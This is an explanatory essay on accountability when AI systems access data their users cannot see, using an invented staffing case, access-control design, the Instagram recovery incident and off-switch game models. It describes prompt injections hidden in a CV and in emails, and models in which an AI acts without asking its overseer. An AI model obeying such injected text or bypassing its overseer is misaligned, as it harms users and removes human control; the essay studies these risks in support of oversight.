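# Accountability when AI systems can access data that human users cannot see

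## Who sees what, and what accountability requires

Asymmetric access means that an AI system can read data that its user or overseer cannot. An office assistant may search personnel files that are closed to the manager asking the question. A benefits agency's system may draw on medical records that the caseworker is not allowed to open, and an intelligence analyst may receive a summary based partly on reports above the analyst's clearance. Organisations have reason to want this because the system can use a confidential fact without another person reading it. But whoever acts on the output may have no way to check it, and if the output harms somebody, it is unclear who can answer for the harm.

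In an invented case, Alice manages a team of consultants and asks the company's AI assistant whom to send to an important client. The assistant searches the company's files, including a sealed complaint file that no employee except the head of personnel may open. It recommends Carla and advises against Ben. The company has configured the assistant to keep restricted files confidential, so when Alice asks why, it answers that it cannot give the reason, and she sends Carla.

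The complaint concerns another employee, who has the same name as Ben and works in a different office. Anyone who knew both men and read the file would quickly notice the mix-up. Alice knows Ben but cannot read the file. The head of personnel can read the file but does not know that anybody asked. Ben could easily explain the mix-up but does not know about it. Sealing the file has not kept all of its information secret, either. Alice can guess from the assistant's refusal that the files contain something damaging, but she would wrongly think it was about Ben.

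### The parties and the machinery

Six roles matter in a case like this, and one person can hold more than one of them.

| Party | Role | In the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Gives the system a request and receives its output | Alice |
| Overseer | Watches, approves or stops what the system does | Alice again, if the company expects her to approve staffing advice before it takes effect |
| Deployer | Puts the system to use and sets what it may access | The company |
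| Provider | Builds or supplies the system | The software firm that sold the assistant |
| Data owner | Decides who may read a given set of data | The head of personnel |
| Affected person | The person about whom the system decides or recommends something | Ben, and in another way his namesake |

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the legal terms "provider" and "deployer". A provider is, roughly, whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The two roles can be hard to separate. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), which describes its authors' assessment of a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation, notes that customers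 adapt systems after delivery and that one organisation can be both developer and user. The data owner's counterpart in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the *information owner*, an official with authority over specified information who also sets the controls on its collection, use and circulation.

The data owner exercises that authority through permissions, rules that let a given person or program read, change or delete a given item. A document usually carries its permissions in an access-control list, which NIST's *access control list* entry describes as "a list of entities, together with their access rights". The list on the complaint file names the head of personnel. It also admits the assistant, which works through a service account, a login that belongs to the program and carries its own permissions whoever is asking. (Security engineers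 call a program that uses its wide permissions for someone who lacks them a confused deputy.)

The file reaches the model by retrieval, the step in which a system looks up documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, show why this step needs watching: search software ranks documents by how well they match the query, and a good match says nothing about who may read them. Safe retrieval, in their formulation, returns only the set

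{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here D is the document collection, q the query, u the user and θ the relevance cut-off. P is the access policy, which assigns "permit" or "deny" to each pair of user and document. When Arceo and Narsing left out the second condition, the access check, on a system shared by several organisations, between 98 and 100 per cent of their test probes retrieved another organisation's data.

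Even with both conditions in place, Alice's answer can draw on a complaint file she may not open. If u stands for the assistant's account rather than Alice, the policy returns "permit" and the assistant includes the file. The relevance condition doesn't exclude it either, because a complaint about either Ben matches the name equally well. By contrast, Microsoft says its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, gathers material for a prompt only from what the signed-in user may already open. That rule would have kept the complaint file out of Alice's answer.

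Alice's case also differs from an ordinary leak. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a worked example in which a junior developer asks a project assistant about financial risks and receives content from a restricted salary file, because the software never checked the developer's rights against the file's access-control list. The developer can at least see the leaked content. Alice's assistant withholds the restricted content but uses it to shape its advice, which protects the file better but leaves her with less to check.

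That leaves the audit log, which records who or what accessed which data, when and for whom. NIST's *audit log* entry defines it as a "chronological record of system activities". For retrieval, *LLM-enabled Applications* recommends log entries that link the user, the query and the document. Such an entry would link Alice's question to the complaint file, but she probably has no right to read the log either.

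### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability more narrowly than everyday speech, where it can mean almost any virtue of an institution. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Many later works on AI have adopted this definition. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies it to AI and states it in terms of what the forum must be able to do: request information about what the actor did, discuss that information with the actor, and sanction the actor.

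Openness is not enough for the information step, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body having the task of scrutinising it. Bovens therefore treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, not a form of it. In the discussion step, the forum can challenge what it has heard. Kun observes that writing on AI accountability often leaves this step out. He finds it missing even from an audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics, his example of accountability done well. The auditors requested information, received it and reached a judgement, with no separate stage of debate.

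Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He still prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but can be very effective at getting a wrong put right. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) collects a broader set of outcomes from earlier work: redress, compensation, penalties and guarantees that the failure will not recur. Ben would presumably care most about getting the next assignment and about the assistant no longer confusing him with somebody else.

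Ben has a strong claim to be part of the forum. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), a person harmed by blameworthy action is almost always entitled to demand explanations, though whether anyone is to blame in this case depends on one's theory of responsibility. It is less obvious who the actor is, but in the sense used here it is a person or an organisation, which can bear consequences. Cranefield and Oren explore what it would take for software agents to account for their own conduct, but an assistant that explained itself fully to Ben would have to disclose the file.

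### Where the relation breaks

Suppose Ben hears that Alice passed him over and asks her why. She can tell him that she consulted the assistant and followed its advice, but she cannot give the reason for the advice because she does not know it. So the information step fails, and it could fail in a worse way if Ben were given a false reason. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI in government agencies, notes that language models can generate plausible explanations that do not reflect what drove an output, and recommends checking them against the record. If the assistant had falsely cited Ben's "limited experience in the client's industry", Alice might well have passed that on in good faith. She could not have checked it, because she is not allowed to open the record that would show it was false.

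The discussion fails however long Ben and Alice talk, because Ben cannot say "that complaint is about someone else" until he knows there is a complaint.

The company could still impose consequences, such as reprimanding Alice or giving Ben the next client. But a superior who has not seen the file can only judge whether Alice was right to trust the assistant, not whether the reason was true. A reprimand would also punish Alice for an error she had no way of finding.

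Kun describes accountability as a way of managing an information gap between an actor, which knows what it did, and a forum, which has to get that knowledge from the actor. Asymmetric access produces a more unusual gap, in which the actor does not know either. The standard remedy is more disclosure, but Kun concedes that disclosure can conflict with privacy. They conflict here because the namesake and whoever complained about him both have a fair claim to keeping the seal in place.

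The company might truthfully reply that a human manager approves every recommendation. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies relevant to accountability in language-model applications and found that authors regularly invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. Here the company can name Alice as the reviewer, and she has the authority to overrule a recommendation, but she has no evidence on which to judge it.

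Accountability is still possible inside the company. The head of personnel could open the file, see that it concerns the wrong Ben, and answer for the mistake to a forum with the right to read it. But someone would first have to tell the head of personnel to look, and nobody in the story knows enough to do that.

### Four situations, and a different problem

The most hopeful case of hidden data is when Alice lacks authorisation but somebody else has it, because a check is still possible. The difficulty is getting the right person to make it.

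Data can also be sealed from everyone. Suppose several firms pool their complaint records in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to hide its contents even from the machine's operator, and only the model reads them there. No head of personnel, or anyone else, can open the record and notice the second Ben, so any assurance has to come from evidence about the software and the data that went in.

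Now suppose the assistant had drawn on forty thousand pages of project notes that Alice was allowed to read. She wouldn't have time to read them all, but she could read a sample or follow a citation to its page. The danger is that she would approve the advice without doing either. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests detecting this by looking for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could physically check them, and for officials who never override the system. Neither sign would help the company much in Alice's actual case, because she isn't allowed to see the data behind the advice about Ben. She could spend an afternoon on that advice and reject it half the time without having checked any of the data.

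Finally, the user may see the data while the affected person does not. If Alice had been able to open the complaint file, she would probably have caught the mistake, but if she had missed it, Ben would have been no better able to correct her. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) calls this shallow opacity and gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out the reasons. The party in power has chosen to withhold the reasons and could instead disclose them. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), which sets out what different people need from an AI answer, says the question for individuals is whether they can check for themselves what the answer rests on, which neither Ben nor Alice can do in the original case.

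All four situations differ from the better-known "black box" problem, in which even experts cannot explain how a trained model gets from its input to its output. Alice could find the error by reading the complaint file, even if she knew nothing about how the model works. Without the file, even a complete explanation of the model would not tell her whether the complaint is about her Ben. A ten-line program with the rule "exclude anyone whose name appears in a complaint" would have wrongly excluded him in the same way, even though such a program is easy to understand.

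Secrecy about a method falls somewhere in between. Kun recounts how the Houston school district rated teachers with proprietary software that linked them to their students' test results. Neither the teachers nor the district could learn how the software arrived at its scores, yet the district used the scores in decisions ranging from merit pay to dismissal. The teachers won in court about a decade after the software was introduced, and the district stopped using it. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) would class this concealment as accidental opacity, which comes from avoidable conditions such as institutional secrecy, rather than the opacity intrinsic to complex models. The Houston vendor withheld the calculation itself, whereas the information withheld in Alice's case is a fact used in a calculation.

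The two problems compound each other. If the head of personnel opens the file and sees the wrong Ben, that doesn't prove the file produced the advice, because retrieval may have supplied it along with nineteen other documents. The company could run Alice's request again without the file and compare the answers. It would have to repeat the test many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

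## How an AI system comes to see more than its user

The assistant's answer to Alice included information from the complaint file because the company had put the assistant's own account on the file's access-control list. A system can come to see more than its user in several other ways, and tracing a request from the question to the data and back reveals most of them.

Alice signs in and types a question. The assistant's software, which sits between her and the language model, identifies her from her sign-in. It turns her question into searches and database queries and sends each one with a credential. If the credential is the assistant's own, the system can already reach more data than she can. The search may also run on an index, a copy of the company's documents prepared for searching, and the copy may lack the permissions of the originals. The software adds the results to the model's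 input beside Alice's question. Training on company files may also have given the model facts that are not in those results. The model may pass part of the job to agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out steps, and each agent can have its own permissions. Finally, the answer goes to Alice and perhaps to other people with different access rights.

The system can lose Alice's identity at any of these points, even when nobody attacks it. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), Krti Tallam of the AI vendor Kamiwaza reports a fault in a company's production platform. A gateway was supposed to confine each session to one shared workspace. When it failed to tie a session to its workspace, it silently fell back to a general login, and later requests reached material outside the workspace. The engineers changed the gateway so that the request fails instead.

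### One payroll query, run twice

The choice of credential matters most. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "show me all employee salaries" as an example. Suppose Alice types this at a company with 400 employees, where she is allowed to see only the salaries of the nine consultants on her team. The assistant can fetch the data through its service account or with a delegated credential, a token that lets it act for Alice within her rights.

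| Step | Service account | Delegated credential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice signs in | The assistant knows who she is | The assistant knows who she is |
| The assistant gets a credential | It uses its own stored login for the payroll database | It exchanges proof of Alice's sign-in for a token that names her |
| The database checks permissions | The assistant may read all 400 rows | Alice may read 9 rows |
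| Data enters the model's input | 400 salaries | 9 salaries |
| Something keeps the other 391 salaries from Alice | The model's instructions, or a filter on its answer | The salaries never left the database |
| The database logs the access | Under the assistant's name | Under Alice's name, ideally with the assistant's beside it |

In the service-account run, the database applies its rule correctly to the account that sent the query, but it receives nothing that identifies Alice as the person asking. Even if the assistant shows Alice only her nine rows, it has read the other 391. If she then asks whether her team is underpaid, the answer may depend on salaries she cannot check.

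The delegated run depends on exchanging one token for another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) is an internet standard for this exchange and covers both impersonation and delegation. The token that reaches the payroll database identifies only Alice under impersonation, while under delegation it also shows that the assistant is acting for her, which is more useful to anyone who later has to work out what happened. This record is harder to keep when a request passes through several systems. McGuinness (2026) notes in a draft proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards supply some of the parts but no consistent way to record who acts for whom across the different kinds of token.

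Delegation can give the assistant more access than it needs. If it inherits all of Alice's rights to answer one payroll question, it can also open her mailbox. Tallam points out that this breaks the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Delegation also doesn't work for a nightly report, because no user is signed in whose rights the assistant could use. And it can make an answer badly incomplete. If Alice asks for the average salary at the company, the assistant can average only the nine salaries she is allowed to see, and the result will mislead her unless the assistant tells her this. The service account could average all 400 salaries without showing her anybody's pay, which is one of the better arguments for wide access.

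### The confused deputy

The service-account problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

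Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission. Making the compiler check file names wouldn't have worked well, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, some might legitimately write to the one that held the billing file, and that directory held other sensitive files too. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own permission, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

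His preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no such reference to give the compiler. A delegated credential is similar in that the authority to read the payroll comes with Alice's request.

Any sentence in a language model's input can act as a request. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Databases once had a similar weakness, which developers fixed by strictly separating commands from data. David C doubts that anyone can do the same for language models and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. In one example from the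 article, a job applicant hides text in a CV that tells the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The recruiter may open the same CV and not notice the text, so access can be asymmetric even when the user has permission to read the whole document.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds two differences from Hardy's case. A model's decision is probabilistic, so the same request may fail once and succeed the next time. Authority also passes through a chain of people, programs and services. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, where a stranger's email asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify which program is calling it but not that the request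 came from the stranger's email. The finance agent is unlikely to object, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes.

An agent can overstep even when its user is honest. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, note that an honest employee may ask for something that the circumstances do not permit, and that the relevant circumstances, such as an approval or a customer's consent, often appear only in business records. The agent has to look them up, and it can read something it should not in the process. In one example, an agent receives a request to pay a new recipient, under a policy that it must verify the recipient before opening the confidential bank record. If it fetches the policy and the bank record together, it may discover that verification failed and correctly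 refuse to pay, but it will already have read the record.

### Account recovery at Instagram

A large incident in 2026 had the same structure. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, describes an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask the tool to email a password-reset link, but the system did not properly check that the address they gave belonged to the account, so strangers received links for other people's accounts. If the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, the strangers could then log in and see direct messages, birth dates and contact details. Meta says it does not know what personal information, if any, they accessed.

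According to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), Meta reported in a filing in Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people and began about 17 April. Meta discovered it on 31 May. The company calls its count of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound because some of the logins may have been by the accounts' owners, and the same presumably applies to the total.

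Accounts differ on what went wrong. Gizmodo relays press reports that hackers got the chatbot to link their email addresses to accounts they did not own. Meta says in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". These accounts can both be true if the chatbot passed on the request as its designers intended but there was no working check behind it. In either case, the support system had the authority to start a reset for accounts that the person asking did not own, and it did so on request. Meta disabled the tool on the day it found the problem and promised to repair the address check before relaunching it. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a March report by The Information that an in-house Meta agent had already exposed user data to unauthorised people.

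### Where a delegated credential does not help

A delegated credential restricts access only where a system checks it. To build a search index, a program reads the company's documents in advance, usually under an account with wide access. It splits them into passages and stores a numerical representation of each, so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Unless the program also copies each document's access-control list to its passages, the search software cannot determine who may read them. The payroll database would have checked Alice's token and denied her access to the salary table, but the index contains a copy of the table and does not check her token.

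Copied permissions also go out of date, and Tallam describes a tradeoff in when to check them. A system that checks only at the start of a long job may keep reading a file after its owner has restricted access, but checking at every access may force it to abandon the job halfway.

An AI system can reveal what a confidential document says without opening it, if the model was trained on that document. Companies fine-tune models by training them further on a smaller collection, such as their own files. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on confidential pay policies. An employee outside the personnel department who uses the model may learn those policies, perhaps in paraphrase and without trying to. The model answers without opening a file, so no access check takes place. Filtering the output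 is a weak defence, because a filter cannot identify which sentences derive from documents the user is not allowed to see. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues have a commercial interest in the problem, since they work at Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning product that uses their approach. But many other researchers support the underlying finding that models can reproduce parts of their training data.

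Restricted information can also reach the wrong person when the assistant stays within its user's access rights. Suppose Alice asks for a draft reply to a client, with a copy to a subcontractor. The assistant searches her mailbox with her credential and finds the project's revenue, which neither recipient is allowed to see. Her credential lets the assistant use any document she can read, but only documents that all three people are allowed to read are safe to use in the reply.

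Reading the draft before she sends it is not a reliable way for Alice to catch the problem either. Bhatt and colleagues describe a vendor's demonstration on an email assistant in which an incoming message contained text that the assistant processed but the user did not see. The text influenced what the assistant looked up, and a confidential figure went out in a reply that looked harmless to the user who approved it.

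Sometimes a user may read each of several documents but should not see a conclusion drawn from combining them. Suppose Alice may see another department's monthly wage bill and its list of new starters. The bill rises from £412,000 in March to £418,500 in April, and one person joined on 1 April. If nothing else changed, that person earns £6,500 a month. Alice could work this out herself if she thought to, but an assistant with both documents in its input might include the figure in a summary unasked. Tallam calls this aggregation inference. The problem is to decide whether a user who may read documents d₁ to dⱼ may also see a result r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ) that the system derives from them. Access-control lists don't settle this, because they apply to documents and r did not exist until the model produced it. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved.

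Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested how easily a questioner could reach such conclusions by combining answers from several agents. They divided tables among the agents so that each table was harmless alone. One agent might have customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. A questioner that combined the three could infer that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. Across 119 scenarios, the questioner succeeded in over 60 per cent of the sensitive cases when the agents' only defence was to reason step by step before answering. The researchers gave the questioner a correct plan of attack, so this figure is closer to a ceiling than to a typical rate. The models tested date from 2025.

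The same experiment shows why refusing is a poor fix. When the agents also reasoned about what the questioner might be trying to learn, they blocked 89 to 97 per cent of sensitive queries, but their success on harmless questions fell to between 53 and 62 per cent, from between 64 and 76 per cent with the basic defence. Insurers need to combine records to spot duplicate claims, even though combining records can also expose a patient.

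### One assistant for every compartment

These routes matter most in intelligence agencies, which divide their secrets into compartments and open each one only to people who need it for their work. A high clearance alone does not give access. Compartments limit how much any one person can leak, and an assistant that serves everyone can remove that limit.

Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst interviewed in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), says that "compartmentalization goes out the window" when an AI assistant knows all of the agency's secrets. For example, an analyst working on Iraq should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, but could ask the assistant for those sources' real names. Raymond now runs Unstructured, which sells software for preparing such data, so he benefits from this concern. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic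 and International Studies, another former CIA analyst, describes the same dilemma: "Feed it enough, it knows too much", but with too little it cannot do its job.

An assistant that serves several analysts through one service account needs access to everything that at least one of them may read. Every compartment added for one analyst therefore increases the amount of material that the assistant can read and analysts outside that compartment cannot. Few human officers would have such broad access, and those who did would not spend their days answering questions from colleagues with less access. Fine-tuning one model on all the compartments would be worse, because the material would no longer be in separate documents that could be withheld.

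An analyst could also receive a secret without noticing. In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions imagines an index that covers several levels of classification. The system retrieves a relevant document above the analyst's clearance, and the analyst sees only "a neat, summarized answer that is also a data spill". She might then unknowingly disclose the secret in a report to colleagues with the same clearance. Wilcom's case is hypothetical, and German does not report an actual spill of this kind either.

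German describes systems that try to preserve the compartments by giving each analyst's assistant a separate library. An Iraq analyst's assistant then can't answer questions about China because its library contains nothing on China. Wilcom objects that separate stores duplicate data and lose context. He prefers a single index in which every passage is labeled with its classification and compartment, and a filter checks these labels against the user's rights. This keeps the context, but it also puts all the compartments in one index, so a wrong label or a fault in the filter can expose material from any of them.

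## What hidden information does to human oversight

Alice had the authority to overrule the assistant but no evidence to base that decision on. Researchers have used game theory to work out how much such authority is worth. Their models reduce the situation to a few payoffs and probabilities, so one can calculate when a person with an off switch will choose not to use it, and whether that choice is right given what she knows.

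### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but does not know U. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

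Say the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2. If the robot waits and the human knows what she wants, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10, for an average of 0.6 × 10 = +6. Waiting therefore beats the next best choice by 4. The general formula for this gain, Δ, is

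Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

E stands for an average and P for a probability. The first term is the benefit of waiting compared with switching off immediately (6 in the example), and the second is the harm avoided by waiting compared with acting immediately (4). Neither can be negative, so a robot with this aim never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

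A robot gains from asking a human before it acts only because of what she knows. If it is already certain how much the action is worth to her, it gains nothing by asking, and does worse if she might choose wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) derives the same result by showing that waiting then yields a weighted average of acting and switching off, which cannot beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Unlike the toddler, the adult in their game reasons well and knows everything that determines whether the action is good, since the robot is uncertain only about her preferences. An overseer who cannot open the file that determines whether an action is good still reasons well, but she lacks that knowledge.

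### When the best plan bypasses the human

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. The two still share a payoff, the human is perfectly rational and the AI loses nothing by asking her, but each sees only part of the situation.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a script for the job. The script is equally likely to be legacy code that works on 1.0 or modern code that works on 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the script yields the payoffs below, and not running it yields 0.

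| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay where they are) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. The user does not know the type of code, so on version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, while on version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = +2 and agrees. The four cases are equally likely and yield 0, 0, −1 and +5, an average of +1.

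Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code yields +3 or −1. When the AI asks, the user can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which yields 0 or +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other plan does as well. So even when the AI shares the user's goal exactly and the user always reasons correctly, the AI does best by bypassing her half the time. If the AI could tell her the type of code each time, she could make every decision herself and average (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.

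Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions with no loss in payoff, even if neither knows the whole situation. In this model, an assistant that can read every file its overseer can read, and some that she cannot, has little to gain from asking her. Her approval improves the result only if she knows something that is not in the files, as Alice might from having worked with Ben. Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may leave out things people care about. Accountability may be one of them, since a person who has to answer for a decision needs a real chance to make it, whether or not her involvement improves it.

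Giving the human more information can make the AI ask her less. In a variant of the file example, there are three versions of the operating system, and the user sees only the first digit of the version number. Under the best plan, the AI asks every time, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, the best plan is for the AI to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking, for an average payoff of 4/3. The full number lets her tell good cases from bad for one type of code, but only if she knows the code is of that type, which she can infer because the AI asks only about that type.

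Limited communication can also make an AI ask the human less often. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI faces one of three situations, two of them rare. If it can send no message, its best plan is always to ask. If it can choose between two messages, it can tell the human which rare situation has come up, and act alone in the common one. When each rare situation has a probability of 1 per cent, the AI then asks only 2 per cent of the time. With three messages it can always tell her which situation it faces, and it can go back to asking every time. (With the payoffs as printed, always asking does equally well in the two-message case, but raising one payoff slightly makes acting alone in the common situation better.) An assistant that may hint at what a sealed file contains, but may not disclose it, is in the same position as the AI with two messages.

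All of this assumes that the human works out what a request from the AI implies. If she ignores the implication, giving her more information can lower the payoff, and an AI that shares her goal could do better by keeping her less informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds related incentives for an assistant to interfere with what the human observes. The assistant may interfere to pass on private information, though this destroys other useful information. It may also interfere to learn what she wants, but that incentive disappears if she can tell it her preferences.

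### The warehouse robot

In the file example, the user and the AI each know half of the answer. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a case closer to Alice's, in which only the AI knows whether its proposal is dangerous. A floor operator with no background in robotics supervises a warehouse robot, which proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf at high speed. The robot's cameras and force sensors detect whether the shelf is sound, but the operator cannot see their readings. Only she knows how much each possible outcome matters to her.

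| Outcome | Chance if the shelf is unsound | Chance if it is sound | Value to the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The stack topples and blocks the aisle | 0.70 | 0 | −1000 |
| The robot drops the item | 0.20 | 0 | −700 |
| Normal retrieval | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Faster, with the item slightly out of place | 0 | 0.15 | +200 |
| 30 per cent faster, no incident | 0 | 0.80 | +500 |

Multiplying each value by its chance gives the worth of the retrieval in either case:

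Unsound: 0.70 × (−1000) + 0.20 × (−700) + 0.10 × 0 = −840

Sound: 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 + 0.05 × 0 = +430

Both sides know that there is a 30 per cent chance that the shelf is unsound. The operator's expected payoff from letting the robot go ahead is therefore 0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = +49. Stopping it would yield 0, so she lets it go ahead, which is the right decision given what she knows. But this time the robot's sensors have detected that the bracket is about to give way.

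Let q be her estimate of the chance that the shelf is unsound, and assume she neither gains nor loses by stepping in. She steps in when (1 − q) × 430 − q × 840 < 0, which means q > 430/1270 ≈ 0.34. At q = 0.30, she is just below this threshold, so she does not step in.

Under Tong's rules, she can stop the robot only if it first asks for a review, and asking incurs a loss of 100. If she treats requests as routine, she learns nothing from one, so she still puts the chance of danger at 30 per cent and lets the retrieval proceed. Asking would then incur that loss without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, at an expected loss of 840.

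The result changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsound. A request then raises her estimate from 0.30 to 1. The retrieval is now worth −840 to her, and she stops it. To calculate the gain, Tong also allows for the robot's uncertainty about her. There is a 0.5 chance that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop an unsafe retrieval, and otherwise she would let it proceed and the request would be wasted. When the shelf is unsound, asking thus saves 0.5 × 840 = 420 on average and costs 100. Since this happens 30 per cent of the time, the gain over never asking is

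0.30 × (420 − 100) = 96

The gain is larger for an operator who does want to stop unsafe retrievals. It is 0.30 × (840 − 100) = 222, on top of the +49 she expected before.

Asking is worthwhile as long as the chance that she would want to stop exceeds 100/840 ≈ 0.12. This threshold does not depend on q, because a reliable warning makes her earlier opinion of the shelves irrelevant. Without a reliable warning, that opinion determines whether she acts on a request, and a safer warehouse can leave her worse off. If 35 per cent of shelves were unsound, she would step in whenever the robot asked. The robot would then ask about every unsound shelf, and she could expect 0.65 × 430 − 0.35 × 100 = +244.5. At 30 per cent, she is just confident enough in the shelves to disregard a request, and she can expect only +49.

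A credible request discloses very little, so it is attractive where data must stay confidential. For example, an operator can learn that she should stop a robot without learning what its sensors measured. Tong describes a similar case in software, in which a coding agent finds a hidden fault that its proposed change would expose, and a chief executive with no technical background has to approve the change.

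It would not have saved Ben, though. The robot's sensor readings about the shelf are accurate, but the assistant had a file about another man, so it had no correct information to warn Alice with. A warning based on that file would only have made her more confident in the mistake.

The operator can also learn from experience. An unsound shelf leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item nine times in ten, and a sound one never does, so the first accident shows that the shelf is unsound, though only after a serious loss. Alternatively, the robot can keep asking whenever the shelf is unsound. In Tong's version, she ignores the first request but takes it into account from the next round on. Alice can't learn this way, because nothing topples when she sends Carla. The client may be happy, and Alice never finds out that the advice about Ben was wrong.

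### When the probabilities or the goals are wrong

The operator's decision depends on an estimate of 30 per cent, and she would step in if it were only five points higher. An overseer may have no such estimate for the system she watches. Alice, for example, does not know how often the assistant confuses two people with the same name.

The robot also shares the operator's goal. If its designers instead rewarded it only for completed retrievals, it would never ask, since a request could only lead to a stop. Under Tong's rules, the operator could then do nothing. Even if she could step in at any time, she could not infer from this robot's silence that the shelf was sound, as she could with a robot that reports every unsound shelf. Her estimate would stay at 30 per cent and, expecting +49, she would let the robot go ahead.

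A robot can also have the opposite fault and ask before every retrieval, perhaps because its maker wants to avoid blame. Its requests carry no information either. She keeps approving them, and each retrieval is now worth 49 − 100 = −51.

A warning that sometimes fails is still useful. If the robot failed to warn about one unsound shelf in four, the gain to the operator who wants to stop unsafe retrievals would fall from 222 to about 167. But she would need to know that the robot does not always warn her, or she might rely on it and drop other safeguards.

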